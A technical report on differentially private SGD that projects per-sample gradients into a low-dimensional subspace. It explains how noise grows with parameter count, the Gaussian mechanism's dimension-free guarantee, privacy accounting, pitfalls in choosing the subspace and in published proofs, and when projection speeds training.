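# Projecting per-sample gradients into a low-dimensional subspace in DP-SGD: noise, signal and the Gaussian mechanism's guarantee

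## DP-SGD and why its noise grows with the number of parameters

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method for training machine learning models, usually neural networks, on sensitive data so that the finished model reveals little about any single training example. Ordinary gradient descent improves a model through many small updates to its parameters. DP-SGD also limits how much each example can contribute to an update and adds random noise to the update. Because the noise is added to every parameter, its total size grows with the number of parameters, which can greatly reduce a large model's accuracy. To recover some of that accuracy, some methods restrict both the update and its noise to a small number of directions in parameter space (a low-dimensional subspace).

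### What a trained model can reveal

The case for accepting some loss of accuracy is clearest with medical records. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, on 378,035 clinical notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice, the sort of details that appear on an appointment reminder. In 95.9% of its generations, the model reproduced text from the training notes word for word. The generated notes also identified patients who had had an abortion with a score of 0.91 and patients with HIV with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompts containing only public facts, such as age and occupation, recovered almost no text and revealed diagnoses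 no better than chance. In an earlier case study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records, and the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, which US law shields from disclosure.

Some of this overlap is harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the matching tokens (words or pieces of words) as template language, such as section headings. More generally, a capable model can complete text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages and found that it reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside. They argue that a claim of memorization requires comparing text the model trained on with similar text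 it did not. The diagnosis test on the clinical model made such a comparison, using matched patients whose notes stayed out of training, so it is the more informative of that study's two results.

A model can perform well on new data and still leak private information about its training data. Papernot and Thakurta point out in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* that generalization describes a model's average behaviour, while privacy has to hold for everyone, including a patient whose record is unlike anyone else's.

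### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison between "with this record" and "without it" into a requirement on the training procedure. Let M be a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and outputs a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

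One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of both mean stronger privacy. With ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so if an outcome has a 1% chance without a given patient's record, it has at most about a 7.4% chance with it. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the theoretical guarantee is weak. Papernot and Thakurta concede that useful models often need values of ε with guarantees this weak.

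The standard way to meet the requirement is to add noise, an idea that predates its use in deep learning by a decade. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) considered databases that add a little Gaussian or exponentially distributed noise to the true answer to each query. DP-SGD treats each model update as such a query.

A large recent example is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the first step. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a "record" is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model the openings of roughly a million training samples and detected no memorized continuation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that occur at least five times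 in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these exactly, against 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model from a similar recipe. The two findings are compatible, because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time and text that recurs in many sequences gets weaker protection. (Diwan and colleagues had no comparison with unseen text either, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable rather than memorized.)

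Private training lowers VaultGemma's test scores. It answers 51.8% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while the non-private Gemma 3 1B answers 71.3%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the scores are 11.2% and 39.8%. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap, since VaultGemma also uses the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe. Sinha and colleagues estimate that today's private models are about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

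### One step of DP-SGD

*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang, 2026) credits Abadi and colleagues with adapting private gradient descent to deep learning in 2016. Their algorithm is still the usual starting point. Suppose the model has d trainable parameters, which form a vector θ, and the private dataset has N examples. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch. Each example enters at random with the same small probability, so that the batch contains B examples on average.
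2. For each example i in the batch, compute the per-sample gradient gᵢ, the gradient of the loss on that example alone. It is a vector with d entries, one for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter.
3. Clip each per-sample gradient to length at most C, the clipping norm: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged.
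4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add a noise vector z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I). This means d independent draws from a normal distribution, one for each parameter, all with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide the noisy sum by B.
7. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + z)/B, where η is the learning rate.

Without clipping, a single example's gradient could have any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its presence. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum of gradients by at most C (the sum's *sensitivity*), and σ sets the size of the noise relative to C. An accounting procedure then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. DP-SGD takes more time and memory than ordinary training because it must compute every example's gradient separately, not only the batch average. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*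 (2025) notes that DP-SGD is also highly sensitive to the choice of clipping norm, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size.

For the division in step 6, the original algorithm uses the *expected* batch size rather than the number of examples actually drawn, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) recounts. The expected size is a constant, so dividing by it reveals nothing about who was in the batch.

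### How long the noise vector is

After the division by B, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation s = σC/B. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, and each of the d entries has expected square s². Hence

E‖z/B‖² = d · s² = d · σ²C²/B².

The length of the noise vector is close to √d · s, where d is the number of parameters and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. When d is large, this length hardly varies between draws. For the same s, a model with a hundred times as many parameters therefore receives a noise vector about ten times as long.

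The signal does not grow with d in this way. The average clipped gradient over a batch of B examples is G = (1/B)Σᵢ ḡᵢ. Each clipped gradient has length at most C, so by the triangle inequality G also has length at most C, regardless of d. G reaches this bound only if every gradient is at least C long before clipping and they all point in the same direction. In practice the gradients of different examples partly cancel, so G is shorter.

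If σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, then s = 0.001. With ten thousand parameters, the noise vector has length about 0.1, a tenth of the signal's maximum length. With a million parameters, the noise is about as long as that maximum, and with a hundred million it is about ten times as long. The extra noise does not improve privacy because, as Zhang observes, the privacy loss does not depend on d when σ, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ are fixed.

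Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, compared the length of the noise with that of the gradient in residual networks, a common type of image classifier, with 20 to 110 layers. They set the noise for ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and concluded that it overwhelms the gradient as the model grows. They measured the networks at initialization, so their results don't show how the comparison changes during training.

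A longer noise vector does not necessarily make the model proportionally worse, but theory connects the two in at least one simple case. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of DP-SGD for linear regression when every step uses the whole dataset. The bound scales as d/N + d³/(ε²N²), where the second term comes from the privacy noise. That term grows faster with d than the formula above would suggest, but the theorem also assumes that C is at least of order d, which would explain two of the three powers.

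One measure of the problem is the noise-to-signal ratio R = d·s²/‖G‖², the expected squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the average clipped gradient. Since ‖G‖ is at most C, R is at least dσ²/B². This bound depends on σ, B and d but not on C, because once most gradients are longer than C, lowering C shrinks the signal and the noise together.

Privacy limits how far σ can be lowered. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) prove that if the algorithm shuffles the data instead of sampling it and makes M updates, either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or a worst-case attacker has a substantial advantage. This threshold falls very slowly, from about 0.23 at ten thousand updates to 0.19 at a million.

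Larger batches work better but require more compute. VaultGemma used σ ≈ 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, so with a billion parameters its noise vector has a length of about 0.04 C. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the length would be about 19 C. Google ran the training on 2,048 chips, and Sinha and colleagues shortened the training sequences partly to make such large batches feasible. Even at this batch size, R may still be too high. It would be about 14 if cancellation left the average gradient with a length of a hundredth of C.

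### Projection onto a subspace

The remaining quantity is d. Training a smaller model would reduce it, but the noise formula depends only on the number of directions that receive noise, which can be smaller than the number of parameters. Yu and colleagues asked whether one could reduce the dimension of the gradients before adding the noise. Orthogonal projection performs this reduction.

A gradient with three coordinates can be drawn as an arrow in a room. The gradient g = (6, 3, 2) runs from a corner of the floor to the point six units along one wall, three along the other and two up, so its length is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. Its orthogonal projection onto the floor is (6, 3, 0), the shadow it would cast under light shining straight down. The residual is the vertical part that the projection leaves out, (0, 0, 2).

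In matrix form, let V be the 3-by-2 matrix whose columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the two directions along the walls. Then:

- Vᵀg = (6, 3) gives the position of the shadow's tip in floor coordinates, two numbers instead of three.
- VVᵀg = (6, 3, 0) is the same shadow as an arrow in the room.
- g − VVᵀg = (0, 0, 2) is the residual.

The shadow and the residual meet at a right angle, so their squared lengths add up to the arrow's, 45 + 4 = 49. The shadow therefore accounts for 45/49, or about 92%, of the arrow's squared length. For a batch gradient, this share is called the *captured energy* α.

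Only the sizes change in higher dimensions. The basis V becomes a d-by-k matrix with orthonormal columns (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), and the floor becomes the k-dimensional subspace they span. This subspace can have any orientation. Zhang uses the special case in which every column lies along the axis of one parameter, which amounts to training k chosen parameters and freezing the others. Yu and colleagues use directions that can mix many parameters.

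Suppose now that each of the k numbers in Vᵀg receives a noise draw with standard deviation s. Multiplying by V returns the result to the full parameter space without changing its length, so the expected squared length of the noise is k·s² instead of d·s², a ratio of ρ = k/d. In the room example, the expected squared length of the noise falls by a third, from 3s² to 2s², while that of the gradient falls by 8%. In the example with a million parameters, a subspace of 1,000 dimensions would cut the length of the noise from 1 to about 0.03. How much of the gradient would survive depends on which 1,000 directions V contains.

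The idea behind every method of this kind is to add noise in only k of the d directions, which reduces the noise's energy to k/d of its original value but loses any signal in the other d − k directions.

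## What the Gaussian mechanism guarantees for clipped, projected gradients

Adding noise in k directions instead of d does not weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that the choice of subspace reveals nothing about the private data. This follows from the Gaussian mechanism, which computes a vector from the data and adds independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to each coordinate. Its guarantee depends on how far one record can move the vector relative to that standard deviation, and not on the number of coordinates.

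### One record's effect on one noisy sum

Let V be a basis with k orthonormal columns, fixed before anyone looks at the private data, and let gᵢ be the per-sample gradients of a batch, all computed at the same parameters θ. A step that projects the gradients and then clips them runs as follows.

1. Project each gradient: pᵢ = Vᵀgᵢ, a vector with k entries.
2. Clip it to length at most C, as in ordinary DP-SGD, which gives p̄ᵢ .
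3. Sum the results: h = Σᵢ p̄ᵢ.
4. Add noise z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I), now in k dimensions.
5. Return to the full parameter space: V(h + z)/B.

The last step is post-processing because it uses only the noisy sum h + z, the basis and a constant. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that post-processing cannot make two datasets easier to tell apart, so the privacy of the whole step depends on the noisy sum.

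Let D be a batch and D′ the same batch with one more record. θ and V are the same for both batches, so the shared records contribute identical terms to both sums. The sums differ only by the new record's clipped vector, Δ = h(D′) − h(D) = p̄_new. Clipping ensures ‖Δ‖ ≤ C, so the sensitivity of the sum is C.

Suppose an attacker knows every record in D, along with θ and V, and wants to find out whether the extra record was included. The attacker can compute h(D) and subtract it from the noisy sum. The result is y = z if the record was absent and y = Δ + z if it was present.

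Rotate the coordinate axes of the k-dimensional space until the first one points along Δ. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every direction looks the same after any rotation, so z still consists of k independent draws. In the new coordinates Δ = (‖Δ‖, 0, …, 0). The other k − 1 coordinates of y contain pure noise whether or not the record took part, and that noise is independent of the first coordinate, so they are useless to the attacker. The first coordinate follows N(0, σ²C²) or N(‖Δ‖, σ²C²). Dividing by σC turns the choice into N(0, 1) against N(‖Δ‖/(σC), 1). The two are easiest to tell apart when ‖Δ‖ = C, and the attacker's problem is then to distinguish

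N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1) on the basis of a single draw.

The probability densities lead to the same conclusion without a rotation. The logarithm of the ratio between the density of y with the record and its density without the record is

(Δᵀy − ‖Δ‖²/2) / (σ²C²).

The logarithm depends on y only through Δᵀy, the component of y along Δ. With C = 1, σ = 2, Δ = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (3, −1), Δᵀy is 1 and the logarithm is (1 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125, so the observed output is 1.13 times as likely with the record as without it. Adding a thousand coordinates in which Δ is zero would not change this ratio.

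Neither d nor k appears in the final comparison, so projection at a fixed σ shortens the noise vector without adding any privacy. Raising σ would add privacy, but it would also lengthen the noise vector. In the earlier example, which went from a million dimensions to 1,000, σ could rise by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, before the noise vector was as long as in the full space.

Some records receive more protection than the formula indicates. If a record's projected gradient has length C/10, it shifts the distribution the attacker sees by only 1/(10σ) standard deviations of the noise. But the guarantee must also cover a record whose gradient lies entirely inside the subspace.

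Dong and colleagues define a mechanism as μ-Gaussian differentially private if deciding whether a record is present is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1). For the noisy sum above, μ = 1/σ. An attacker who tolerates a false-alarm rate a will miss the record with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best possible attack detects the record 26% of the time with σ = 1 and 13% of the time with σ = 2, compared with 5% for blind guessing. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to 7%.

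### How much noise a given ε and δ require

Most published guarantees use ε and δ, so σ has to be converted. The classical calibration states that the Gaussian mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where σ is again the noise multiplier. For one release with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 4.84.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state the classical formula for ε and δ strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that it fails when ε is large enough. For any δ of practical interest, the mechanism needs σ of at least 1/√(2ε), but the formula's σ shrinks like 1/ε and eventually falls below that bound. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this happens at ε ≈ 47, and the formula certainly gives too little noise for any larger ε. Users of the formula sometimes drop the restriction on ε. For example, Mulrooney, Gupta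 and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*, restate it for every ε > 0, although the privacy theorem for their own algorithm uses a different expression.

Balle and Wang replace the formula with an exact condition. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ.

There is no closed-form solution for σ, but a computer finds it quickly by bisection. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 3.73. The first term is then about 0.000162 and the second about 0.000152, a difference of 0.00001. The squared length of the noise is 41% lower than under the classical calibration, for the same guarantee.

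The classical formula gives a larger σ than necessary for two reasons. First, its proof requires the privacy loss, a random quantity equal to the logarithm of the density ratio, to exceed ε with probability at most δ. This criterion is sufficient for privacy but stricter than the definition, which leads to the second term in the exact condition. Second, the proof approximates the tail of the normal distribution by a simpler expression. Using the exact tail but keeping the strict criterion would give σ ≈ 4.38, so the criterion accounts for more than half of the difference between the classical and exact values of σ.

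Dong and colleagues derive the same exact condition from Gaussian differential privacy, with μ in place of 1/σ. Their version also shows how much information a single pair (ε, δ) leaves out. With σ = 3.73, an attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the record at most 8.4% of the time, whereas the pair ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ alone only limits detection to e × 5%, or 13.6%.

### From one step to a whole run

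Training repeats the noisy release thousands of times, and each step uses parameters θ that depend on earlier noisy outputs. Dong and colleagues prove that the guarantees of such steps combine, a result called adaptive composition, as long as each step is private *for every fixed value of the earlier outputs*. In DP-SGD, fixing the earlier outputs also fixes θ, so the argument for a single step applies.

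When Gaussian mechanisms are composed, the squares of their μ values add, so T steps with the same σ give a total μ of √T/σ. This follows from the geometry above. Placing the T noisy sums end to end gives one vector with kT coordinates. A record can shift each block by at most C, so by Pythagoras it shifts the whole vector by at most √T · C.

Fourteen releases with σ = 3.73 have a total μ of about 1, the same as one release with σ = 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4. Adding up fourteen (1, 10⁻⁵) guarantees would give ε = 14 and δ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

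Many DP-SGD implementations do their accounting with Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017). It measures how far apart two output distributions P and Q are by the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1,

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^λ],

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. (Papers usually write α for the order.) Higher orders give more weight to the rare outputs that reveal the most. For two Gaussians with standard deviation s whose means lie a distance D apart, the divergence is λD²/(2s²), which *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) derives by completing the square in the exponent. One noisy sum in DP-SGD has D ≤ C and s = σC, so it costs at most λ/(2σ²).

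The Rényi divergence doesn't depend on the dimension either, as *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) shows for a query with n coordinates. The reason is easy to see in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026), a computer-checked development of the theory that treats the n-dimensional mechanism as n one-dimensional ones. The divergences of the coordinates add up to λ/(2s²) times the sum of the squared coordinate differences, and that sum is the squared distance D². Spreading a record's influence over more coordinates leaves the total unchanged if D stays the same.

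Rényi divergence bounds add over steps at each order λ. If the total is c(λ), then ε is the smallest value of c(λ) + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) over all λ. For the fourteen releases, the best order is about 5.8 and gives ε ≈ 5.3, somewhat looser than the exact 4.4. The method is convenient because steps with different noise levels or sampling rates can be combined by addition. Zhang's two-phase algorithm, for example, adds the bounds for a warm-up phase and a main phase before converting to ε.

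Fourteen steps already give ε ≈ 4.4 with fairly heavy noise, so a run of thousands of steps would be hopeless if every record took part in every step. Random batches solve this problem. Under Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently with probability q. If the record stays out, the output does not depend on it at all. The output distribution with the record in the dataset is therefore a mixture, (1 − q)P + qQ, where P is the distribution when the record is out of the batch and Q the distribution when it is in. If one noisy sum satisfies Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ for every set S of outputs, then

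(1 − q)P(S) + qQ(S) ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P(S) + qδ.

The inequality also holds in the other direction with the same constants, so the sampled step is private with ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ. With q = 0.01, a step with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ improves to ε′ ≈ 0.017 and δ′ = 10⁻⁷. This gain holds only if the attacker does not learn who was in the batch.

The exact privacy loss over many sampled steps has no simple formula. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem showing that a long sequence of steps that each leak very little behaves approximately like a single Gaussian mechanism. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applies this to neural networks, where training typically takes tens of thousands of steps. For Poisson sampling, the approximation is μ ≈ q√(T(e^{1/σ²} − 1)). With σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, μ is about 0.41, compared with about 32 without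 sampling. The approximation can understate the privacy loss, so a formal guarantee also needs an upper bound, such as the one from Rényi accounting.

### Where the subspace may come from

The single-step proof requires V to be the same for both datasets. V can be chosen in advance (including at random), computed from public data, or computed from outputs that are already private. The last option is allowed because, under adaptive composition, the analysis of each step treats earlier outputs as fixed. A V computed from those outputs is therefore fixed within a step, though it may change between steps. Zhang uses this rule to pick the k parameters to train. The algorithm ranks the parameters using only the noisy gradients from the warm-up phase, so the ranking adds no privacy loss beyond that of the warm-up.

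A basis computed from the raw private gradients breaks the guarantee completely. Suppose that a model has two parameters and that dataset D contains two records, each with gradient (3, 0). The algorithm projects onto the single direction that captures the most squared gradient length, which for D is the horizontal axis. D′ contains one more record, with gradient (1, 1). The sum of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ is now

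- 19 and 1 in the first row,
- 1 and 1 in the second row,

and its leading eigenvector points about 3.2 degrees above the horizontal.

The algorithm clips, adds noise along the chosen direction and updates the parameters. The update therefore always lies on the horizontal line with D and on the tilted line with D′. The two lines meet only at the origin, which a Gaussian draw hits with probability zero, so an attacker who sees the update can tell D from D′ by checking whether its second coordinate is zero. In the definition of differential privacy, let S be the horizontal line. The probability of S is 1 under D and 0 under D′, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, and δ must be 1 however large σ is.

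In a real network, one record might rotate the subspace far less, but any rotation that moves the subspace is enough for this attack. Publishing only the final model might make the attack harder, because that model mixes updates from many different subspaces. The standard proof would still give no privacy guarantee, because it requires every step to be private.

Mulrooney and colleagues accept that gradients must be clipped and noised before a method computes its subspace by singular value decomposition, which finds a matrix's dominant directions. Using noisy gradients affects the quality of the subspace, but that is a separate matter from privacy. Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, avoid the problem by computing the leading directions from a small public dataset. Their algorithm recomputes these directions at every step using the current parameters, which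 is allowed because the parameters are themselves computed from earlier noisy outputs.

### The order of clipping, projection and noise

The step described above projects, clips and then adds noise. Because clipping comes after projection, it limits the length of the vectors that are summed, so the sensitivity is C for any projection matrix, orthonormal or not. Mulrooney and colleagues rely on this when they project with random Gaussian matrices, which can lengthen a gradient considerably. Clipping afterwards limits every projected gradient to length C.

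Zhou and colleagues add the noise first and then project. The noisy gradient in all d dimensions already has the full DP-SGD guarantee, and the projection is post-processing as long as V meets the condition above. With a basis taken from raw private gradients, the projection would use the private data again and would no longer count as post-processing. Balle and Wang recommend post-processing of this general kind. The noise distribution is public, so anyone may use it to clean up a noisy output without spending privacy. (How the two orders compare in accuracy is a different question, since clipping acts on different vectors.)

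Zhou and colleagues' theorem assumes that no per-sample gradient is longer than a known constant, and their algorithm does not clip gradients. Such a constant is rarely known for neural networks, so an implementation needs to clip for the guarantee to hold.

The remaining order is to clip in d dimensions, project, and then add noise in k dimensions. A record's contribution to the sum then has length at most C times the largest factor by which the projection matrix can stretch a vector. If the matrix has orthonormal columns, projection never lengthens a vector, so this factor is 1 and the sensitivity remains C.

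A random Gaussian matrix, however, can lengthen a vector. Let A be a d-by-k matrix whose entries are independent draws from N(0, 1/k). Multiplying a given vector by Aᵀ preserves its squared length on average, but lengthens it in nearly half of all draws of A. The vector that Aᵀ stretches most grows by a factor of roughly 1 + √(d/k), which is about 33 for a million parameters and k = 1,000.

How much this matters depends on when the algorithm draws the matrix. If it draws a fresh matrix at every step, the extra record's clipped gradient is fixed before the draw, and an extreme stretch is very unlikely. For k = 1,000, a standard tail bound shows that the chance of lengthening a given vector by more than 17% is below one in ten billion. Over 10,000 steps, this adds at most 10⁻⁶ to δ, so a σ about 17% higher would restore the guarantee. For k = 10, the same calculation gives roughly three times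 the noise. If the algorithm instead keeps one matrix for many steps, the parameters come to depend on it, and a gradient could line up with the direction the matrix stretches most, so only the worst-case factor is safe.

D2P2-SGD, which Jiang, Hasan and colleagues (2025) present in *Balancing Utility and Privacy*, uses this order with a fresh Gaussian matrix at each step. In their privacy proof, Jiang and colleagues take the sensitivity to be 1 because clipping limits every per-sample gradient to length 1, but they do not bound how far the matrix then stretches those gradients. They justify the projection as post-processing of a noisy gradient, but their algorithm adds the noise after the first multiplication by the matrix, so only the second multiplication, which returns the result to d dimensions, is post-processing.

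The accuracy theorems in the same paper also allow the matrix entries to have any variance σ_A². Doubling σ_A doubles each record's contribution to the projected sum, but the noise required by the privacy theorem does not depend on σ_A. The stated guarantee therefore lacks a proof. The correction to the noise is modest if the entries have unit variance, k is large and the paper's scaling is used. Clipping after the projection would make the correction unnecessary.

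### What lies outside the guarantee

The algorithm uses gradients from the public dataset without noise, so the people whose records are in that dataset receive no protection. Zhou and colleagues state this as a premise. Zhang argues that for clinical records, financial risk models and studies of rare diseases, there is often no data that is both similar to the private data and appropriate to treat as public.

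Choosing hyperparameters can also leak information. A theorem about DP-SGD covers one training run with settings chosen independently of the private data, but in practice researchers train several times and keep the best settings. For example, Mulrooney and colleagues selected the clipping norm and learning rate for their image models by grid search, and Jiang and colleagues tuned most of their settings by hand. If someone runs 20 trials on the private data, each with the same μ, composition bounds the total by √20 · μ, or about 4.5 times the μ of a single run. This is a worst-case bound, but an ε computed only for the final run omits any privacy loss from the search.

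The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one record" means. The proof above adds or removes a record, whereas Dong and colleagues replace one record with another. Replacement removes one clipped vector from the sum and adds a different one. If the two point in opposite directions, the sum can move by as much as 2C, which doubles μ at the same σ. The σ of 3.73 that gives ε = 1 for an added record therefore gives ε of about 2.2 for a replaced one, and keeping ε at 1 requires twice the noise. Two papers that define the difference differently can thus report the same ε for guarantees of different strength.

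The same reasoning applies to people with several records. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-private mechanism is mμ-private for a group of m records. The family-medicine dataset that Ronaghi and colleagues used averages 14 notes per patient. If each note counted as a record, the bound on μ for a patient with 14 notes would be 14 times the stated value. Clipping one combined gradient per patient would avoid this increase.

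Finally, many implementations compute ε for a different sampling method from the one they use. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size and requires random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. Most deep learning systems instead shuffle the data and cut them into batches of equal size. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most DP-SGD implementations do the same but report the ε for Poisson sampling. Shuffling puts each record in one batch per pass (apart from a few leftovers), whereas under Poisson sampling a record may miss every batch. Ertan and van Dijk cite earlier results by Chua and colleagues showing that shuffled training has weaker provable guarantees, so the reported ε can be too low.

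The lower bound on σ that the previous section described for shuffled data also holds for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors. Correct sampling therefore closes the accounting gap but still requires substantial noise. For a single pass over 10⁸ records with δ = 10⁻⁸, a σ below the threshold forces ε to be at least about 1. That is mild for one pass, but standard accounting gives ε far above 10 for realistic numbers of passes. Newer schemes, such as assigning each record to a random batch independently of the others, aim to combine the convenience of shuffling with guarantees close to those of Poisson sampling.

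Methods that use projection still have this gap. Zhang's privacy theorem assumes Poisson sampling, but the algorithm as written draws fixed-size batches. In a fixed-size batch, a new record replaces another, so the sum of clipped gradients can change by as much as 2C instead of C.

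## When projection lowers the noise relative to the signal

Projection keeps a fraction ρ = k/d of the noise's energy and a fraction α, the captured energy, of the average clipped gradient's energy. The noise-to-signal ratio therefore changes from R to ρR/α, so it falls whenever α > ρ.

In the earlier example with a million parameters (C = 1, σ = 1, B = 1,000), the noise vector has length 1.0, and projecting onto a subspace of k = 1,000 dimensions (ρ = 0.001) cuts it to 0.032. If the average clipped gradient has length 0.2, R is 25 before projection. A subspace that captures half of the gradient's energy shortens the gradient only to 0.14, so R falls to 0.05. A random subspace captures about a thousandth of the energy, which shortens the gradient to 0.006 and leaves R at 25.

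A subspace with α slightly above ρ can lower the noise-to-signal ratio and still slow training, because the projected gradient is shorter than the original and points less directly downhill. To tell when projection speeds up training, one has to measure how much progress an update makes.

### The squared error of one update

Zhang measures how far an update lies from the noiseless gradient G. A restricted update misses the residual gradient, which has squared length (1 − α)‖G‖², and it carries noise of expected squared length k·s². The two errors are at right angles, so their squared lengths add. The full DP-SGD update misses nothing and carries noise of d·s². Restriction therefore lowers the squared error if

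(1 − α)‖G‖² < (d − k)s²,

that is, if the discarded gradient energy is smaller than the noise energy saved. Zhang states this for a chosen set of parameters, but the algebra is the same for any orthonormal basis.

In the example, the left side is at most 0.04 and the right side is 0.999, so every 1,000-dimensional subspace satisfies the condition, including one orthogonal to the gradient.

The criterion is too lenient because making no update at all also satisfies it whenever R exceeds 1. With k = 0 and α = 0, the condition becomes ‖G‖² < d·s². In the example, the squared error is 0.04 for making no update and 1 for the DP-SGD update. Yet the DP-SGD update improves the model on average if the learning rate is small enough, while making no update never does. The squared error compares the updates before the learning rate shortens them. Multiplying the DP-SGD update by 1/26 reduces its squared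 error to 0.0385, slightly below the 0.04 for making no update.

### The expected decrease of the loss

A more useful measure is how much a step lowers the loss on average when each method uses its own best learning rate. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for DP-SGD in the full parameter space. The conditions below extend that method to projected gradients. They were derived for this report, not taken from published theorems.

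Suppose that the loss curves equally in all directions, with curvature β, and that its gradient is G. An update u with learning rate η lowers the loss by

η · Gᵀu − (βη²/2) · ‖u‖².

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the cost of the curvature, which grows with the square of the step's length. Averaged over the noise, the first term depends only on the mean update m, because the noise has mean zero. The second term includes the noise in full. The best learning rate is η = Gᵀm / (β · E‖u‖²), and the expected decrease is then

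(Gᵀm)² / (2β · E‖u‖²).

For DP-SGD in the full space, m = G and E‖u‖² = (1 + R)‖G‖², so the decrease is 1/(1 + R) of what a noiseless step would achieve, or 1/26 in the example.

If the algorithm adds the noise first and then projects, m is the projected gradient. Then Gᵀm = α‖G‖² and E‖u‖² = (α + ρR)‖G‖², so the decrease is α²/(α + ρR) of the noiseless one. Projection helps if this fraction exceeds 1/(1 + R), which gives the condition for "noise, then project":

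α²(1 + R) > α + ρR.

In the example, this requires α to be above about 0.056. At α = 0.5, progress per step is 12.4 times that of DP-SGD. At α = ρ, the typical value for a random subspace, it is a thousandth of DP-SGD's. For this order, the ratio of progress to DP-SGD's at α = ρ equals ρ for any R, so a random subspace reduces progress in proportion to the dimensions it drops.

Making no update now fails the test because its expected decrease is zero. For any subspace, Zhang's criterion is also easier to pass than either condition derived here, so it can rule out a subspace but cannot show that one helps.

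Nearly all of the twelvefold gain comes from longer steps. The best learning rate is 0.038/β for DP-SGD and 0.95/β for the projected method, about 25 times higher. At DP-SGD's learning rate, the projected method would make 2% less progress than DP-SGD, because it would lose half of the signal without taking the longer steps that the lower noise allows. At the projected method's learning rate, a DP-SGD step would on average raise the loss. A comparison at a single shared learning rate can therefore favour either method.

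These ideal learning rates are not usable in practice. Bu and colleagues point out that they depend on the unknown gradient and curvature, and that choosing them from the private data would violate the privacy guarantee. The calculation gives each method's best possible progress, which a well-tuned run can only approach.

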